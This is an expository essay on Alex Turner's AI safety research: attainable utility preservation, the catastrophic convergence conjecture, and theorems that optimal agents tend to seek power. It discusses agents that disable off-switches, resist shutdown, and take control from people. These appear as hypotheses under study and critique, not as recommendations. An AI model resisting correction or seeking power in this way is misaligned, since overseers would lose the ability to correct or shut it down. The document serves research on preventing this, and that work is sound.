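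The difference matters most when somebody wants to switch the agent off. With randomly drawn goals, an assistant that solved this game in the Correction room would generally disable the off-switch, because it could achieve more by staying on. In the game, this is harmless because the assistant can't delay or prevent the correction, but a real agent might be able to. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximising its own POWER may stop people from correcting it, or wander too far away for them to reach easily.

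They also used the game to score behaviour. They let AUP and an agent that maximised only the task reward each act for ten steps, then calculated how well each could do if it learned the true goal at that point. In Options, AUP scored higher for 78 per cent of 1,000 random goals. In Damage, where the agent shouldn't bump into the pacing person, it scored higher for only 49 per cent, and Turner and colleagues did not know why the results differed. AUP's average score in Damage was still slightly higher, because its wins tended to be larger than its losses.

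When the true goal explicitly penalised the side effect, AUP was far ahead in both rooms, as expected of a method designed to pass these tests. The Damage result shows that avoiding a serious side effect doesn't necessarily help with a typical random goal. Whether the score counts bumping into someone as a serious mistake depends on how many of the plausible goals give weight to that person, and Turner and colleagues admit that it's hard to say how plausible goals should be distributed.

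The same experiment also can't show whether the absolute value signs are right, because a version of AUP without them chose the same actions in both rooms.

The dissertation leaves open whether the game is a fully appropriate way to formalise the problem of side effects. It also leaves open under what conditions an optimal AUP agent would have bounded regret in the game, meaning a guaranteed limit on its shortfall on the true goal. If no such guarantee is possible, Turner would like to know why. In the joint paper, he and his co-authors say that they haven't derived any existing method as a solution to the game, and that choosing a baseline and deciding whether to penalise gains remain "more of an art than a science". So the formal work supports the general advice to keep options open, but it doesn't yet support AUP's particular way of doing so.

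### Deconfusion as a reason for the work

By 2020, Turner was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, partly because of how he expected people to use them. He thought the research was most valuable as deconfusion, which he described as making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gave the example of infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. A student today can avoid the confusion by learning concepts later mathematicians worked out.

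Turner thought work on AUP had been unusually productive in this way. It had shown that impact wasn't mainly about physical change, and trying to fix the formula had taught him how incentives to gain power can return. He did not claim that any single result was clearly necessary for aligning AI.

People can defend almost any research this way after it fails to produce a usable tool. In an online exchange before *Reframing Impact* came out, another participant warned of the danger of claiming that a particular project reduces confusion and then, under pressure, defending only the value of research in general. Turner replied that the deconfusion was "a simple fact" given private information he had, so nobody else could check his claim. But he was already giving this reason before his 2020 verdict, so he didn't invent it afterwards to excuse a disappointing method.

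If a concept has reduced confusion, people might stop making certain mistakes. Turner's examples were about whether most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. Some people say no because chimpanzees don't try to take over the planet, and others say yes because intelligent animals gather resources and thrive. Animals don't pursue their goals optimally, so neither argument is strong evidence about an agent that does. Exposing bad arguments on both sides counts in a concept's favour, although here most of the credit belongs to the formal definition of power.

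A useful concept might also predict results. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner said that his intuitions had predicted the results of AUP's experiments. But the gridworld results came out before the essays, and the effect of varying the number of auxiliary goals in SafeLife surprised him and his colleagues. Despite some progress, Turner still said in 2022 that the most obvious question his dissertation had left unanswered was why AUP works at all.

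Readers' experience is a third kind of evidence. One reader nominated *Reframing Impact* because it had made them much more precise when talking about impact. Another had started applying the same approach to other subjects that confused them. But both liked the essays enough to nominate them, so they may not be typical, and they may have felt less confused without understanding more. It would be more persuasive if the concept had settled a disagreement or led to a discovery. The delayed-specification game is a modest example, since it turned a vague idea about side effects into a score that produced an unexpected result in Damage.

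Turner's later views count against the defence. The essay in which he made it now opens with the same warning as his December 2018 post, that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception. He says this misconception can seriously damage people's understanding of how AI works. The joint paper on the game includes a milder warning in a footnote, that this way of thinking can be misleading. If Turner is right, his readers may have come away with a better understanding of impact but more confused about training. The problem largely doesn't affect the definition of impact, which refers to what people want and doesn't mention reward functions. It affects the game more, because its designers correct the agent by giving it a new reward function. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues call their work "a very small contribution" to building agents that limit their effects, because a formal description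 of a motivation doesn't show how to train an AI to have it.

In a later review of his 2018 post introducing AUP, Turner also wrote that the post had not communicated the key insights well, and that he had spent much of the past year thinking about his mistakes in teaching them. He was writing *Reframing Impact* to fix those mistakes.

Turner also restated the argument in the review. He wrote that, unless an agent has an "evil" goal, it seems to have a reason to hurt people only as a way of becoming more able to achieve its own goal. Designers could therefore penalise it for becoming more able to achieve that goal, without knowing anything about human values or deciding which parts of the world count as objects. This differs from the method in the 2019 paper, which preserves the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner's main question was whether any equation captured exactly what he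 wanted. He thought one did, but he wasn't totally sure.

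## Why the authors doubted the penalty would restrain a highly capable agent

The argument in that review came from a change in what Turner wanted the penalty to prevent. The early experiments dealt mostly with damage, such as a crate stuck in a corner. By 2020, Turner was thinking about agents capable enough to take control from people, and he doubted he could write a formula that would reliably restrain one. These doubts are his, not his co-authors', and several of the sharpest objections came from researchers outside the group.

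### From broken vases to lost control

In August 2019, Turner commented on Matthew Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), a blog post explaining relative reachability and AUP. He described two ways that correcting an agent over several rounds can fail. The agent, like the factory robot that breaks the equipment, might change the world so much that even an agent with the correct goal would struggle to achieve it. Or it might gain or keep so much power that people can't correct it properly.

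AUP's original justification covers only the broken equipment. Another reader of the post understood AUP as a way of keeping as many goals achievable as possible, in the hope that the human goal would be among them. Turner replied that an AI may be able to do the right thing even when people can't get it to. If someone steals your television, for example, they could easily give it back, but you may have no way of making them.

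Turner added that introducing AUP with a penalty over all possible goals had been a mistake and "a total red herring". He wanted an agent that achieves its goal without gaining or losing power. For example, such an agent might make paperclips but lose reward for becoming more or less able to make them.

On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Turner described a modest and an ambitious hope for the research. The modest hope was to stop a robot from breaking things while it does its job. The ambitious one was to get something good out of an extremely powerful AI with an imperfect objective. With such an AI, he said, the biggest loss would come from it taking power from people, not from broken vases. He included both concerns in the abstract of his dissertation, where he asked whether designers could build agents that have limited impact and do not seek power on their own initiative.

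In an online exchange with Krakovna in 2020, he argued for putting power first. A smart enough system, he said, might realise that breaking vases would get it into trouble, and would avoid breaking them as long as people had power over it. This assumes that people notice the damage and object to it. If they do, keeping them in charge also prevents many smaller side effects, while protecting the vases doesn't help keep people in charge.

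Turner also saw power-seeking as a big part of why a slightly wrong objective could lead to disaster. According to Goodhart's law, an agent that optimises a stand-in for what people want will do worse by the real standard. Turner said on AXRP that this didn't tell him why the result should be so bad that everyone dies, and not just a little bad.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

In *Reframing Impact*, Turner turned this answer into the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is that optimal policies for unaligned goals tend to cause catastrophes because gaining power helps an agent achieve its goal. He calls a goal aligned if its optimal policies for a sufficiently far-sighted agent do what people want. A catastrophe is an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike, for example, is a catastrophe for nearly everyone, whatever their goals.

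The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that people who still control the future have not suffered a catastrophe, because with enough energy, time and skill they can still make something good of it. The second is that agents realistically have a reason to take control from people only to gain power for their own goals.

Turner defended the claim about control by pointing out that human wants are fairly robust. Any event is a catastrophe for some imaginable goal. For example, an agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe loses everything the first time somebody does. But something bad in one place doesn't stop people from making things better elsewhere. Most events that would ruin the future for people would therefore ruin it for almost any goal.

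He also allowed exceptions to the conjecture. An agent whose goal is to harm people would cause a catastrophe even if it had no motive to seek power, and an agent whose best policy is to do nothing is harmless even if its goal is unaligned. The conjecture is about a single capable agent in the real world or somewhere similarly complex, so it doesn't cover games like tic-tac-toe or the damage that could build up as many people deploy AI systems.

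If the conjecture is true, designers may be able to prevent catastrophes by removing the agent's incentive to gain power, without having to describe human values. But the conjecture is qualified by "tend to". Even if power-seeking is the usual reason that catastrophic policies are optimal, other reasons could remain after that incentive is removed.

Krakovna doubted the conjecture because she thought a superintelligent AI could cause pandemics, accidental nuclear war or extreme climate change without seeking power, since these disasters don't depend on anyone taking over the world. In her example, an AI working on new viruses in a laboratory accidentally lets one escape. The pandemic doesn't make the AI any better at its task, so a penalty on gains in that ability wouldn't apply, though it would apply when the AI reads a biology textbook.

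Turner had already excluded accidents of this kind, using the example of an AI that triggers a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, liked the conjecture partly because he thought the main aim should be to stop AI systems from causing catastrophes intentionally, rather than to guarantee that they never make mistakes. But some harm is neither a mistake nor an attempt to gain power. An agent might foresee that skipping a safety check will hurt people and skip it anyway, because the check takes time and the agent's goal gives no weight to those people. That plan would be optimal for the agent's goal, even though the agent would gain only a few minutes.

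### The aim and the equations meant to express it

Turner distinguished the informal aim, "achieve the goal without gaining power", which he called AUP-conceptual, from every equation meant to express it. An agent following AUP-conceptual might make a paperclip factory more efficient, but it would not build lots of new factories or copy itself. It would look only at its own abilities, so designers wouldn't need to decide which objects matter or how to compare distant states of the world. For example, rearranging stars that nobody can reach would be an enormous physical change but would not make anyone more powerful.

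An impact measure can fail because its concept isn't what people need, or because its equation doesn't match the concept. Turner thought AUP-conceptual solved the first problem, provided the conjecture was true, but that his equation still didn't fully match the concept. He also admitted that stopping agents from gaining power would restrain good agents as well as bad ones. A good agent then couldn't stabilise the world or stop a dangerous rival on people's behalf.

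Shah questioned whether the aim made sense even informally. He asked how an agent could optimise for something without becoming more able to optimise for it, since most of the work in any long plan is getting into a better position. Turner answered with the case of a factory manager who must make a lot of paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity or upgrading machines. Shah said he understood this only because Turner had named the forbidden actions. He didn't know whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the workers stay longer or switch to a steel with fewer defects, and he asked what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions and put off answering them, though he still felt the idea had some merit.

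His attempt at an equation began with a single auxiliary goal, survival, which gives a reward of 1 when the agent is on and 0 otherwise. This seemed a good stand-in for power, because gathering resources and avoiding shutdown both help an agent survive. But a sufficiently capable agent might become far better at its own goal without much change in what the designers measured.

Turner therefore turned to the idea from his review, a penalty on gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. After several adjustments, the reward was

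$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb E[V^*_R(s_a)]-\mathbb E[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here *V*\*ᵣ is the most task reward the agent could expect from a state onwards, *s*ₐ is the state that follows the action, and *s*_∅ is the state that follows doing nothing. The numerator is how much more future reward the agent could expect after the action than after doing nothing. It leaves out the reward the action earns immediately, so the agent can collect reward without penalty as long as it doesn't become better placed to collect more. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if grabbing immediate reward is safe.

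The equation drops the 2019 method's penalty on losses because a cautious agent often has to pass up the best way of doing its task, and Turner didn't want to punish it for that.

He also changed the number that the penalty is divided by. The older formula divides by the total the agent could attain after waiting. That total grows with the agent's power, so the penalty weakens when it matters most. Suppose an action raises the best attainable total from 249 to 250 compared with waiting, and neither choice earns anything immediately. Dividing the increase of 1 by 249 gives a penalty of about 0.004λ. The new formula divides by the amount the agent loses by waiting one step, which is also about 1 here, so the penalty is about λ.

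Turner argued that if designers kept the new measurement, *V*\*ᵣ, low, they would also keep down the quantity that mattered, which was the agent's ability to earn the reward it maximises. That reward is the task reward minus the penalty. Because the penalty only subtracts, the most the agent can expect to earn is never higher than *V*\*ᵣ. But Turner noted that this argument is limited, because the agent's ability to earn the combined reward can still rise until it reaches *V*\*ᵣ.

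Krakovna strongly disagreed with the proposal. She argued that a set of random goals might cover some of the things people care about, but the agent's own reward usually leaves them out, which is why the agent needs an impact measure. She also didn't see how the new penalty could prevent ordinary side effects, even in principle. In SafeLife, for example, if the task doesn't involve green patterns, destroying them doesn't make the agent better at its task, so it receives no penalty.

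Turner agreed that the new version would do poorly in SafeLife and called it "wildly inappropriate" for such problems. He had designed it for superintelligent agents, and was only slightly more optimistic about it than about the alternatives. The earlier experiments in the small rooms and in SafeLife provide little evidence for it, because they tested a penalty on changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals, mostly counting both gains and losses. The new version penalises only gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. Turner had tried it in just one place, the shutdown room, where the agent resisted shutdown only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for the model-free version.

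Each change to the equation had answered a particular objection, and the critics and Turner drew opposite lessons from this. Krakovna compared the changes to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once added to a faulty model of the planets, and suspected that more problems remained. Stuart Armstrong, who had published some of the earliest suggestions for impact measures, soon found a weakness in how the equation measures inaction. Turner basically agreed, but noted that people had often announced that a problem doomed AUP, and it had then turned out to be a fixable design choice. He would be surprised if this one couldn't be fixed.

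Shah had set a different standard in an earlier discussion of AUP. He wanted an argument covering all possible cases, because he didn't accept that there were no failures if people had merely been unable to think of one. His standard seems right for an agent much more capable than its designers. A record of successful repairs suggests that people can fix the next problem they notice, but such an agent may notice a problem before they do.

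### Lowering the penalty until the agent does something useful

Even with a good measure of power gain, designers must decide how much gain to allow. Turner planned to start with the penalty weight λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it slowly until the agent chooses a reasonable plan. The 2019 paper had suggested the same procedure, but he now had an argument that the first useful plan would not be a catastrophe.

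As an invented example, suppose an agent scores each plan as its reward minus λ times its measured power gain, and doing nothing scores 0. A reasonable plan with a reward of 1 and a gain of 1 scores 1 − λ. A catastrophic plan with a reward of 10 and a gain of 100 scores 10 − 100λ.

| λ | Reasonable plan | Catastrophic plan, gain measured as 100 | Catastrophic plan, gain measured as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
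| 3 | −2 | −290 | −5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −140 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −40 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 5 | 9.75 |

With the correct measurement, the reasonable plan becomes better than doing nothing when λ falls below 1. The catastrophic plan overtakes it only when 10 − 100λ is greater than 1 − λ, which requires λ below 1/11, or about 0.09. Designers who lower λ gradually have a wide range between these two values in which to stop.

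Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, proved a general version of this result in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020). A plan with more reward and more impact overtakes a plan with less of both once 1/λ exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra reward. In the example, this ratio is 99/9 = 11. Designers don't have to list every available plan to use the result. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in reward, then the agent cannot choose a catastrophe until 1/λ is at least three times the value by which it must have chosen a reasonable plan.

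The starting value also matters because this kind of buffer is relative. A designer who starts at λ = 1 without knowing the units of impact may already be past the point of catastrophe. TurnTrout suggested first allowing only the impact of making a single paperclip, then raising the allowance by that amount each time. He acknowledged that estimates of how much worse catastrophes are would remain informal, but thought they would at least concern the right quantity.

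In the comments, Donald Hobson imagined a plan with a huge impact and an even larger utility, and suggested a fixed limit on impact instead of a penalty. The same problem arises in the example if the catastrophic plan has a reward of 1,000. As λ is lowered, that plan beats doing nothing once λ falls below 10, well before the reasonable plan becomes worthwhile, even though the catastrophic plan's gain is measured correctly. Turner answered that utility lies between 0 and 1 and that the agent is safe if the theorem's conditions hold.

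Putting rewards on that scale doesn't help by itself, because dividing every reward by 1,000 changes the values of λ at which the plans appear but not their order. The conditions also require reasonable plans to achieve a large enough share of the best possible reward. A designer might meet them by asking for 100 paperclips. If the task is to make as many paperclips as possible, taking over the planet might yield so many more than running one factory well that the conditions fail.

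A faulty measurement also undermines the procedure. If the formula measures the catastrophic plan's gain as 5 instead of 100, the plan scores 10 − 5λ, and the agent chooses it as soon as λ drops below 2. At that point the reasonable plan still scores less than doing nothing. It also scores less than the catastrophic plan at every lower λ, so the agent never chooses it.

Such an error is more likely to matter than its frequency suggests. Suppose there are a thousand catastrophic plans like this one and the formula measures 999 of them correctly. The agent looks for the plan with the highest score, so it finds the one that the formula measures incorrectly. This procedure is safe only if the formula is accurate for the plans that a search for high scores turns up, not just for a typical plan. A more capable agent searches more plans, so success with weaker agents is limited evidence that the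 procedure would be safe with a stronger one.

Shah doubted that there was a useful range of λ. In an early comment on AUP that Barnett quotes, he thought it would be hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let the AI do something useful. If designers loosened the penalty enough to allow interesting plans, he expected it to allow catastrophic ones too.

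Krakovna raised a similar concern about the version based on the agent's own reward. She suggested an environment in which the agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. It would test whether any λ produced the harmless delivery, or whether the agent switched straight from doing nothing to taking over. The shutdown room couldn't settle this because it has no harmless way to finish the task.

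### The open door and the air in the room

Measurement can also go wrong even when the agent isn't clever enough to look for errors. In Krakovna's door example, the agent has a reason to leave the door open even though the wind will then break a vase. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, worth 10 if the vase survives and 0 if it breaks, and the wind takes one step to reach the vase. Opening the door incurs no penalty, because the agent could still shut it on the next step. Once the door is open, leaving it alone also incurs no penalty, but shutting it incurs a penalty of 10, because that raises the attainable utility from 0 to 10 compared with doing nothing.

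A longer comparison doesn't solve the problem. If the agent simulates each action followed by several steps of doing nothing, it incurs a penalty of 10 for opening the door, because the simulated vase breaks, and another 10 for shutting the door and saving the real vase. Turner pointed out this double penalty on AXRP. The simulation that helped the planning agent accept shutdown further increases the penalty for leaving the house properly.

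Filan, who had discussed the example with Krakovna, asked Turner about two remedies. The penalty could treat people's responses to the agent differently from how it treats the wind. Or it could distinguish steps toward the goal from the goal itself, so that the agent would offset the harm from opening a door but not the benefits of finishing its task. For instance, an agent that cures cancer shouldn't then kill as many people as cancer would have killed, just to keep the world the same.

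Turner could imagine versions of both remedies that would work in practice, but not a clean general solution. He expected either one to get messy and to fail in unusual cases, and said he didn't understand the underlying phenomenon well enough to be sure. Each would also require the designer to specify either which parts of the environment are people or which effects of the task are desirable, and AUP was supposed to make such specifications unnecessary. The version based on the agent's own goal would remove the penalty for shutting the door if the vase has nothing to do with the task, but it would also give the agent no reason to protect the vase.

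When Turner asked researchers in April 2019 for reasons to be pessimistic, Krakovna worried most that impact measures would track things nobody cares about. She expected that random goals in the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Filan's later example on AXRP, about temperature and pressure, raises a similar problem.

The effect of such detail is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the agent can reach two states, one with a vase and one without, and a random goal assigns each a value between 0 and 1. The better of the two is worth 2/3 on average. If the vase breaks, the agent can reach only one state, worth 1/2 on average, so the loss is about 0.17. Now suppose each state comes in 1,000 versions that differ only in the air, and the agent can choose among them. The best of 2,000 random values averages 2,000/2,001 and the best of 1,000 averages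 1,000/1,001, so the loss shrinks to about 0.0005. Breaking the vase hardly affects what the agent can attain because the agent has many other ways to get a high value.

Turner replied that the goals in his proposed real-world version applied to the agent's own actions and observations, not to states of the world, so different arrangements of air molecules would not by themselves change what it did. For example, he said, if the goals were random and based on the colours of camera pixels, painting part of a wall yellow would barely affect them, because the agent could look at another part of the room. He also asked whether the objection applied if survival were the only auxiliary goal, and Krakovna agreed that it didn't, since survival isn't a random goal.

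After further discussion with Shah, Krakovna concluded that the answer depends on how finely outcomes are described. If a goal rewards having a vase, it doesn't matter whether the agent can tell green vases from blue ones. But a random goal defined over the finer description could give the two colours different values, and the penalty would then respond to a difference nobody cares about. She thought both AUP and a suitable version of relative reachability would avoid this if they used the coarsest description that distinguished all outcomes people value differently.

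Finding such a description takes some knowledge of what people value. Describing only what people can perceive wouldn't be enough, because a room full of poisonous gas can look the same as a safe one. Krakovna didn't think this ruled out the approach, since an impact measure only has to be easier to design than a full account of human values. Her compromise is reasonable for a household robot but less reassuring for a highly capable agent, because the penalty doesn't cover any harmful difference that the description leaves out.

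### Turner's estimates in 2020 and his view in 2021

Turner ended *Reframing Impact* in 2020 with a list of estimates, stressing that they were his alone:

| Statement | Turner's credence |
|---|---|
| A simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe exists, as far as the choice of objective is concerned | 25% |
| For superhuman agents, penalising gains in the agent's own attainable utility is better than penalising gains in its attainable utility for other goals | 65% |
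| Some version of AUP solves side effects for subhuman agents in an extremely wide class of real-world tasks | 65% |
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| Agents that powerful reinforcement learning trains on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over the world | 75% |
| AUP-conceptual prevents catastrophe, if the conjecture is true | 85% |
| The attainable utility account describes how people feel impacted | 95% |

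A closed-form solution is an explicit formula that designers could write down. The qualification about the objective sets aside inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on.

Multiplying 70 per cent by 85 per cent gives about a 60 per cent chance that the conjecture is true and that the informal aim would prevent catastrophe. Turner's estimate for a simple formula was less than half that, and it covered every possible formula, not just versions of AUP. His pessimism was therefore mainly about turning the aim into an equation. He was much more hopeful about subhuman agents. This fits the λ example, because an agent that considers fewer plans is less likely to find one that the formula gets badly wrong.

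The figures are personal judgements, not results from a model or an experiment. In the same part of the sequence, Turner listed reasons for hope. The aim was simple, design changes had solved earlier problems, and there were many ways of measuring power, at least one of which might work. But he also noted that any reward function is hard to specify perfectly. This applies to the penalty too, since it is part of the reward. AUP was supposed to protect people from mistakes in the task reward, but with a highly capable agent the designers would also have to avoid mistakes in the penalty.

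By September 2021, he had become more doubtful. Asked on AXRP about stopping a highly capable AI from seeking power, he said he leaned towards thinking there was no clean way to do it within the utility maximisation framework. He still saw some chance of a workable measure that would penalise an agent for vastly increasing its ability to pursue its main goal, but not for making widgets.

Turner also objected more generally to maximising an objective over outcomes. An agent built this way considers everything it could bring about and selects whatever scores highest. He thought that very few objectives would lead such an agent to a non-catastrophic outcome, and that finding one was probably hard. A penalty changes the objective, but the agent still searches all the outcomes for the best score. Turner held this view before he rejected the assumption that a trained agent's reward is its goal.

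In the same period, Turner refused to call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible. In the summer of 2018, he had considered schemes that would build human oversight into the baseline. Under these schemes, "doing nothing" would have meant pressing a button to ask engineers to inspect the agent's plan, then waiting a month or two. If the engineers disliked the plan, they would shut the agent down. The agent would therefore compare a bad plan with a future in which it had very little power, so the plan would incur a large penalty. By 2021, he hadn't thought about these schemes for some time, mostly because he had become more pessimistic about using other parts of AUP on highly capable agents.

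## How asking why the method works led to a formal definition of power

While Turner was losing confidence in the penalty, he was also trying to find out why it had worked. In 2019, he had only intuitive reasons to think that preserving an agent's ability to pursue random goals would protect the things people care about. On AXRP he described an agent that dies, and so can't pursue any goal, and an agent that gets a speed boost, which probably makes it better at pursuing many goals. But these examples don't show when an agent's abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together, or how closely.

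Turner looked for an answer by working out what AUP would do in Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, with only a few states. As he did this, he realised that he was also studying instrumental convergence, the claim that the same intermediate steps are useful for many different goals. For example, if dying makes an agent worse at achieving almost any goal, then an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay alive.

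Most earlier arguments for instrumental convergence were informal. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, for example, imagined a machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis. For a time, Turner wondered whether instrumental convergence had a deep explanation or was just a collection of separate facts. He returned to the problem about every three months for about a year before he extended his results beyond very specific cases.

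### Power as average ability

Turner understood power as the ability to achieve a range of things. He noted on AXRP that the French word *pouvoir* means both "to be able to" and "power". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formally defined this idea as a quantity called POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from power in the ordinary sense. Rohin Shah, who had questioned AUP's aim, and Tadepalli were among the co-authors.

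The definition needs a state *s*, a discount rate γ and a probability distribution 𝒟 over reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Big(\bar V(s,\gamma)-\bar R(s)\Big)$$

V̄(*s*, γ) is the average, over the goals in 𝒟, of the highest total discounted reward an agent could expect for each goal from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts R̄(*s*), the average reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and can't change that. The factor at the front converts a total into an average per step. Without it, the result would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

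Suppose the reward of every state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent is in a room whose only exit leads to a terminal state, which it can never leave. It will collect that state's reward at every later step, so the discounted total of its later rewards is γ/(1 − γ) times that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ at the front of the definition cancels this multiplier, so POWER is the average of the terminal state's reward, 1/2.

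Another room has exits to three different terminal states. The agent picks the one with the highest reward, and the highest of three such random numbers averages 3/4, so this room has POWER 3/4. A room with *n* such exits would have POWER *n*/(*n* + 1), so each extra exit adds less than the one before. The second adds about 0.17, and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

Suppose the agent is at a fork where one path leads to the room with one exit and the other to the room with three. If γ is close to 1, the reward it collects along the way hardly matters, and it heads for the best of the four terminal states. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent takes the path to the three exits for about three quarters of reward functions. If γ is close to 0, it goes to whichever room has the higher reward, so each path is best for half of reward functions.

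Turner and colleagues argue that POWER is better suited to MDPs than empowerment, an older measure of an agent's control over future states. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can observe itself reaching after a chosen number of steps. Suppose two towns each have two restaurants and two cinemas, and a visitor has dinner and then sees a film. In the first town, the visitor can get to both cinemas from either restaurant, while in the second, each restaurant leads to a different cinema. In both towns, the visitor can reach two places after one step and two after two steps, so empowerment is the same. POWER is higher in the first town, because a visitor to the second may have to give up the best film to get the best dinner.

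### Abilities that exist only on paper

POWER assumes that the agent will act optimally for whatever goal it has. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, so by this definition anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues offer a version that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about. Under this version, an agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving to a different state. Suppose an agent could reach any of five terminal states. If it doesn't know how its actions work and moves at random, its POWER is 1/2. Once it has learned how to reach three of the states, its POWER is 3/4, and once it knows how to reach all five, its POWER is 5/6.

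In his dissertation, Turner proves that an agent that doesn't discount future reward (γ = 1) can't expect any action to increase its POWER. Delay doesn't make reward less valuable to this agent, so it can already achieve anything it could achieve after the action. An agent that knows how to earn a fortune therefore doesn't gain POWER by earning it. It can still lose POWER, for example by letting people switch it off, so disabling its off-switch prevents that loss but doesn't increase its POWER.

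On AXRP, Filan raised another awkward case, an agent that has to write down as many digits of pi as possible. It would seem to need a lot of computers, but an optimal policy just writes the correct digits. Turner thought part of the problem was that the formal models leave out an agent's thinking about its own thinking.

### Counting reward functions

POWER depends on the distribution of goals, 𝒟. If 𝒟 contains only the goal of being in the shut-down state, that state has the highest POWER. To avoid relying on one choice of 𝒟, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order.

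Suppose the four terminal states beyond the fork have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0. Of the 24 ways to arrange these rewards, 6 put the 10 on the side with one terminal state and 18 put it on the side with three. These counts are the same for any four different rewards, so the result doesn't require rewards to be uniform or independent.

In the paper, a statement holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations satisfy the statement as satisfy the reverse. Ties don't count either way. Each permutation counts once, even if a designer would be unlikely to choose it.

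The main theorem is about agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. For such an agent, an option is a way of dividing its time between states in the long run. Staying in one terminal state is an option, and so is alternating forever between two states and spending half its time in each. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of options available from the agent's current state. The theorem has two conditions:

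- *D* contains a copy of *D*′. That is, swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns *D*′ into all or part of *D*.
- None of the agent's other options that could be uniquely best for some goal uses a state that appears in *D* or *D*′.

Under these conditions, for most reward functions, ending up in *D* is at least as good as ending up in *D*′. If *D* also has an option outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse statement is false.

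The proof matches each reward function that makes *D*′ strictly better with one that makes *D* strictly better, by swapping the rewards of the paired states. No two functions have the same match, so those favouring *D*′ can't outnumber those favouring *D*. The theorem applies at the fork because the single terminal state on one side has a copy among the three on the other. Leaving ties aside, it guarantees only that at least half of the permutations favour the larger side. The actual share is three quarters.

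Patient agents therefore tend to avoid any particular terminal state if they have several others to choose from. If being switched off is a terminal state, most reward functions favour staying on. In Pac-Man, an agent that runs into a ghost ends up on the game-over screen, while one that survives can reach many other screens, so most reward functions favour surviving even without the game's own scoring.

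On AXRP, Filan asked what would happen if the game-over screen looked the same however the player died. Turner replied that if there is only one such screen, agents that maximise average reward don't necessarily prefer staying alive. He agreed with Filan that these agents are then a poor model of how a smart agent would behave.

Turner and his co-authors also proved a version for every discount rate, but its symmetry condition is harder to meet. All the paths available after one choice must match, step by step, some of the paths available after the other. Turner's example was a person who needs groceries and can either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get lost. After asking, the person can still do everything they could have done after the insult, and the lift is also available. Even a tiny difference in the probabilities of moving between states can break the match. Turner suspected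 that a slightly weaker conclusion would still hold despite such differences.

### When gaining POWER is a detour

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it, as Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample. In a small environment with γ near 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the action leading to less POWER is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

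In one layout with these values, a traveller can settle in a village, a port or a city. They can go straight to a junction, where one-way roads lead to the port and the city, or they can go to the village first and either settle there or continue to the junction. Going to the village first keeps all three places available, while going straight to the junction rules out the village. But for two thirds of reward functions, the port or the city is best, and going through the village only delays the traveller.

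POWER averages over goals, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many. Counting the goals that favour an action instead gives each goal the same weight, regardless of how much is at stake. The fork avoids this mismatch because its two paths share no terminal states, so giving up the larger set is permanent.

### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and colleagues asked whether a million ways of swapping states would guarantee a stronger tendency than one would. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that more swaps can give a stronger guarantee. They also dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal.

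They treat a way of making decisions as a function that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of each outcome. A setting of the parameter favours outcomes *A* over outcomes *B* if it makes *A* more likely than *B*. The function is retargetable from *A* to *B* if some rearrangement of the parameter turns every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*. If there are *n* such rearrangements, and different ones never produce the same new setting, then among all the rearranged versions of any setting, at least *n* times as many favour *B* as favour *A*.

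In a simplified Pac-Man with three possible endings, the agent can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. It chooses the ending with the most utility. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can go to the endings in six ways:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
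| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

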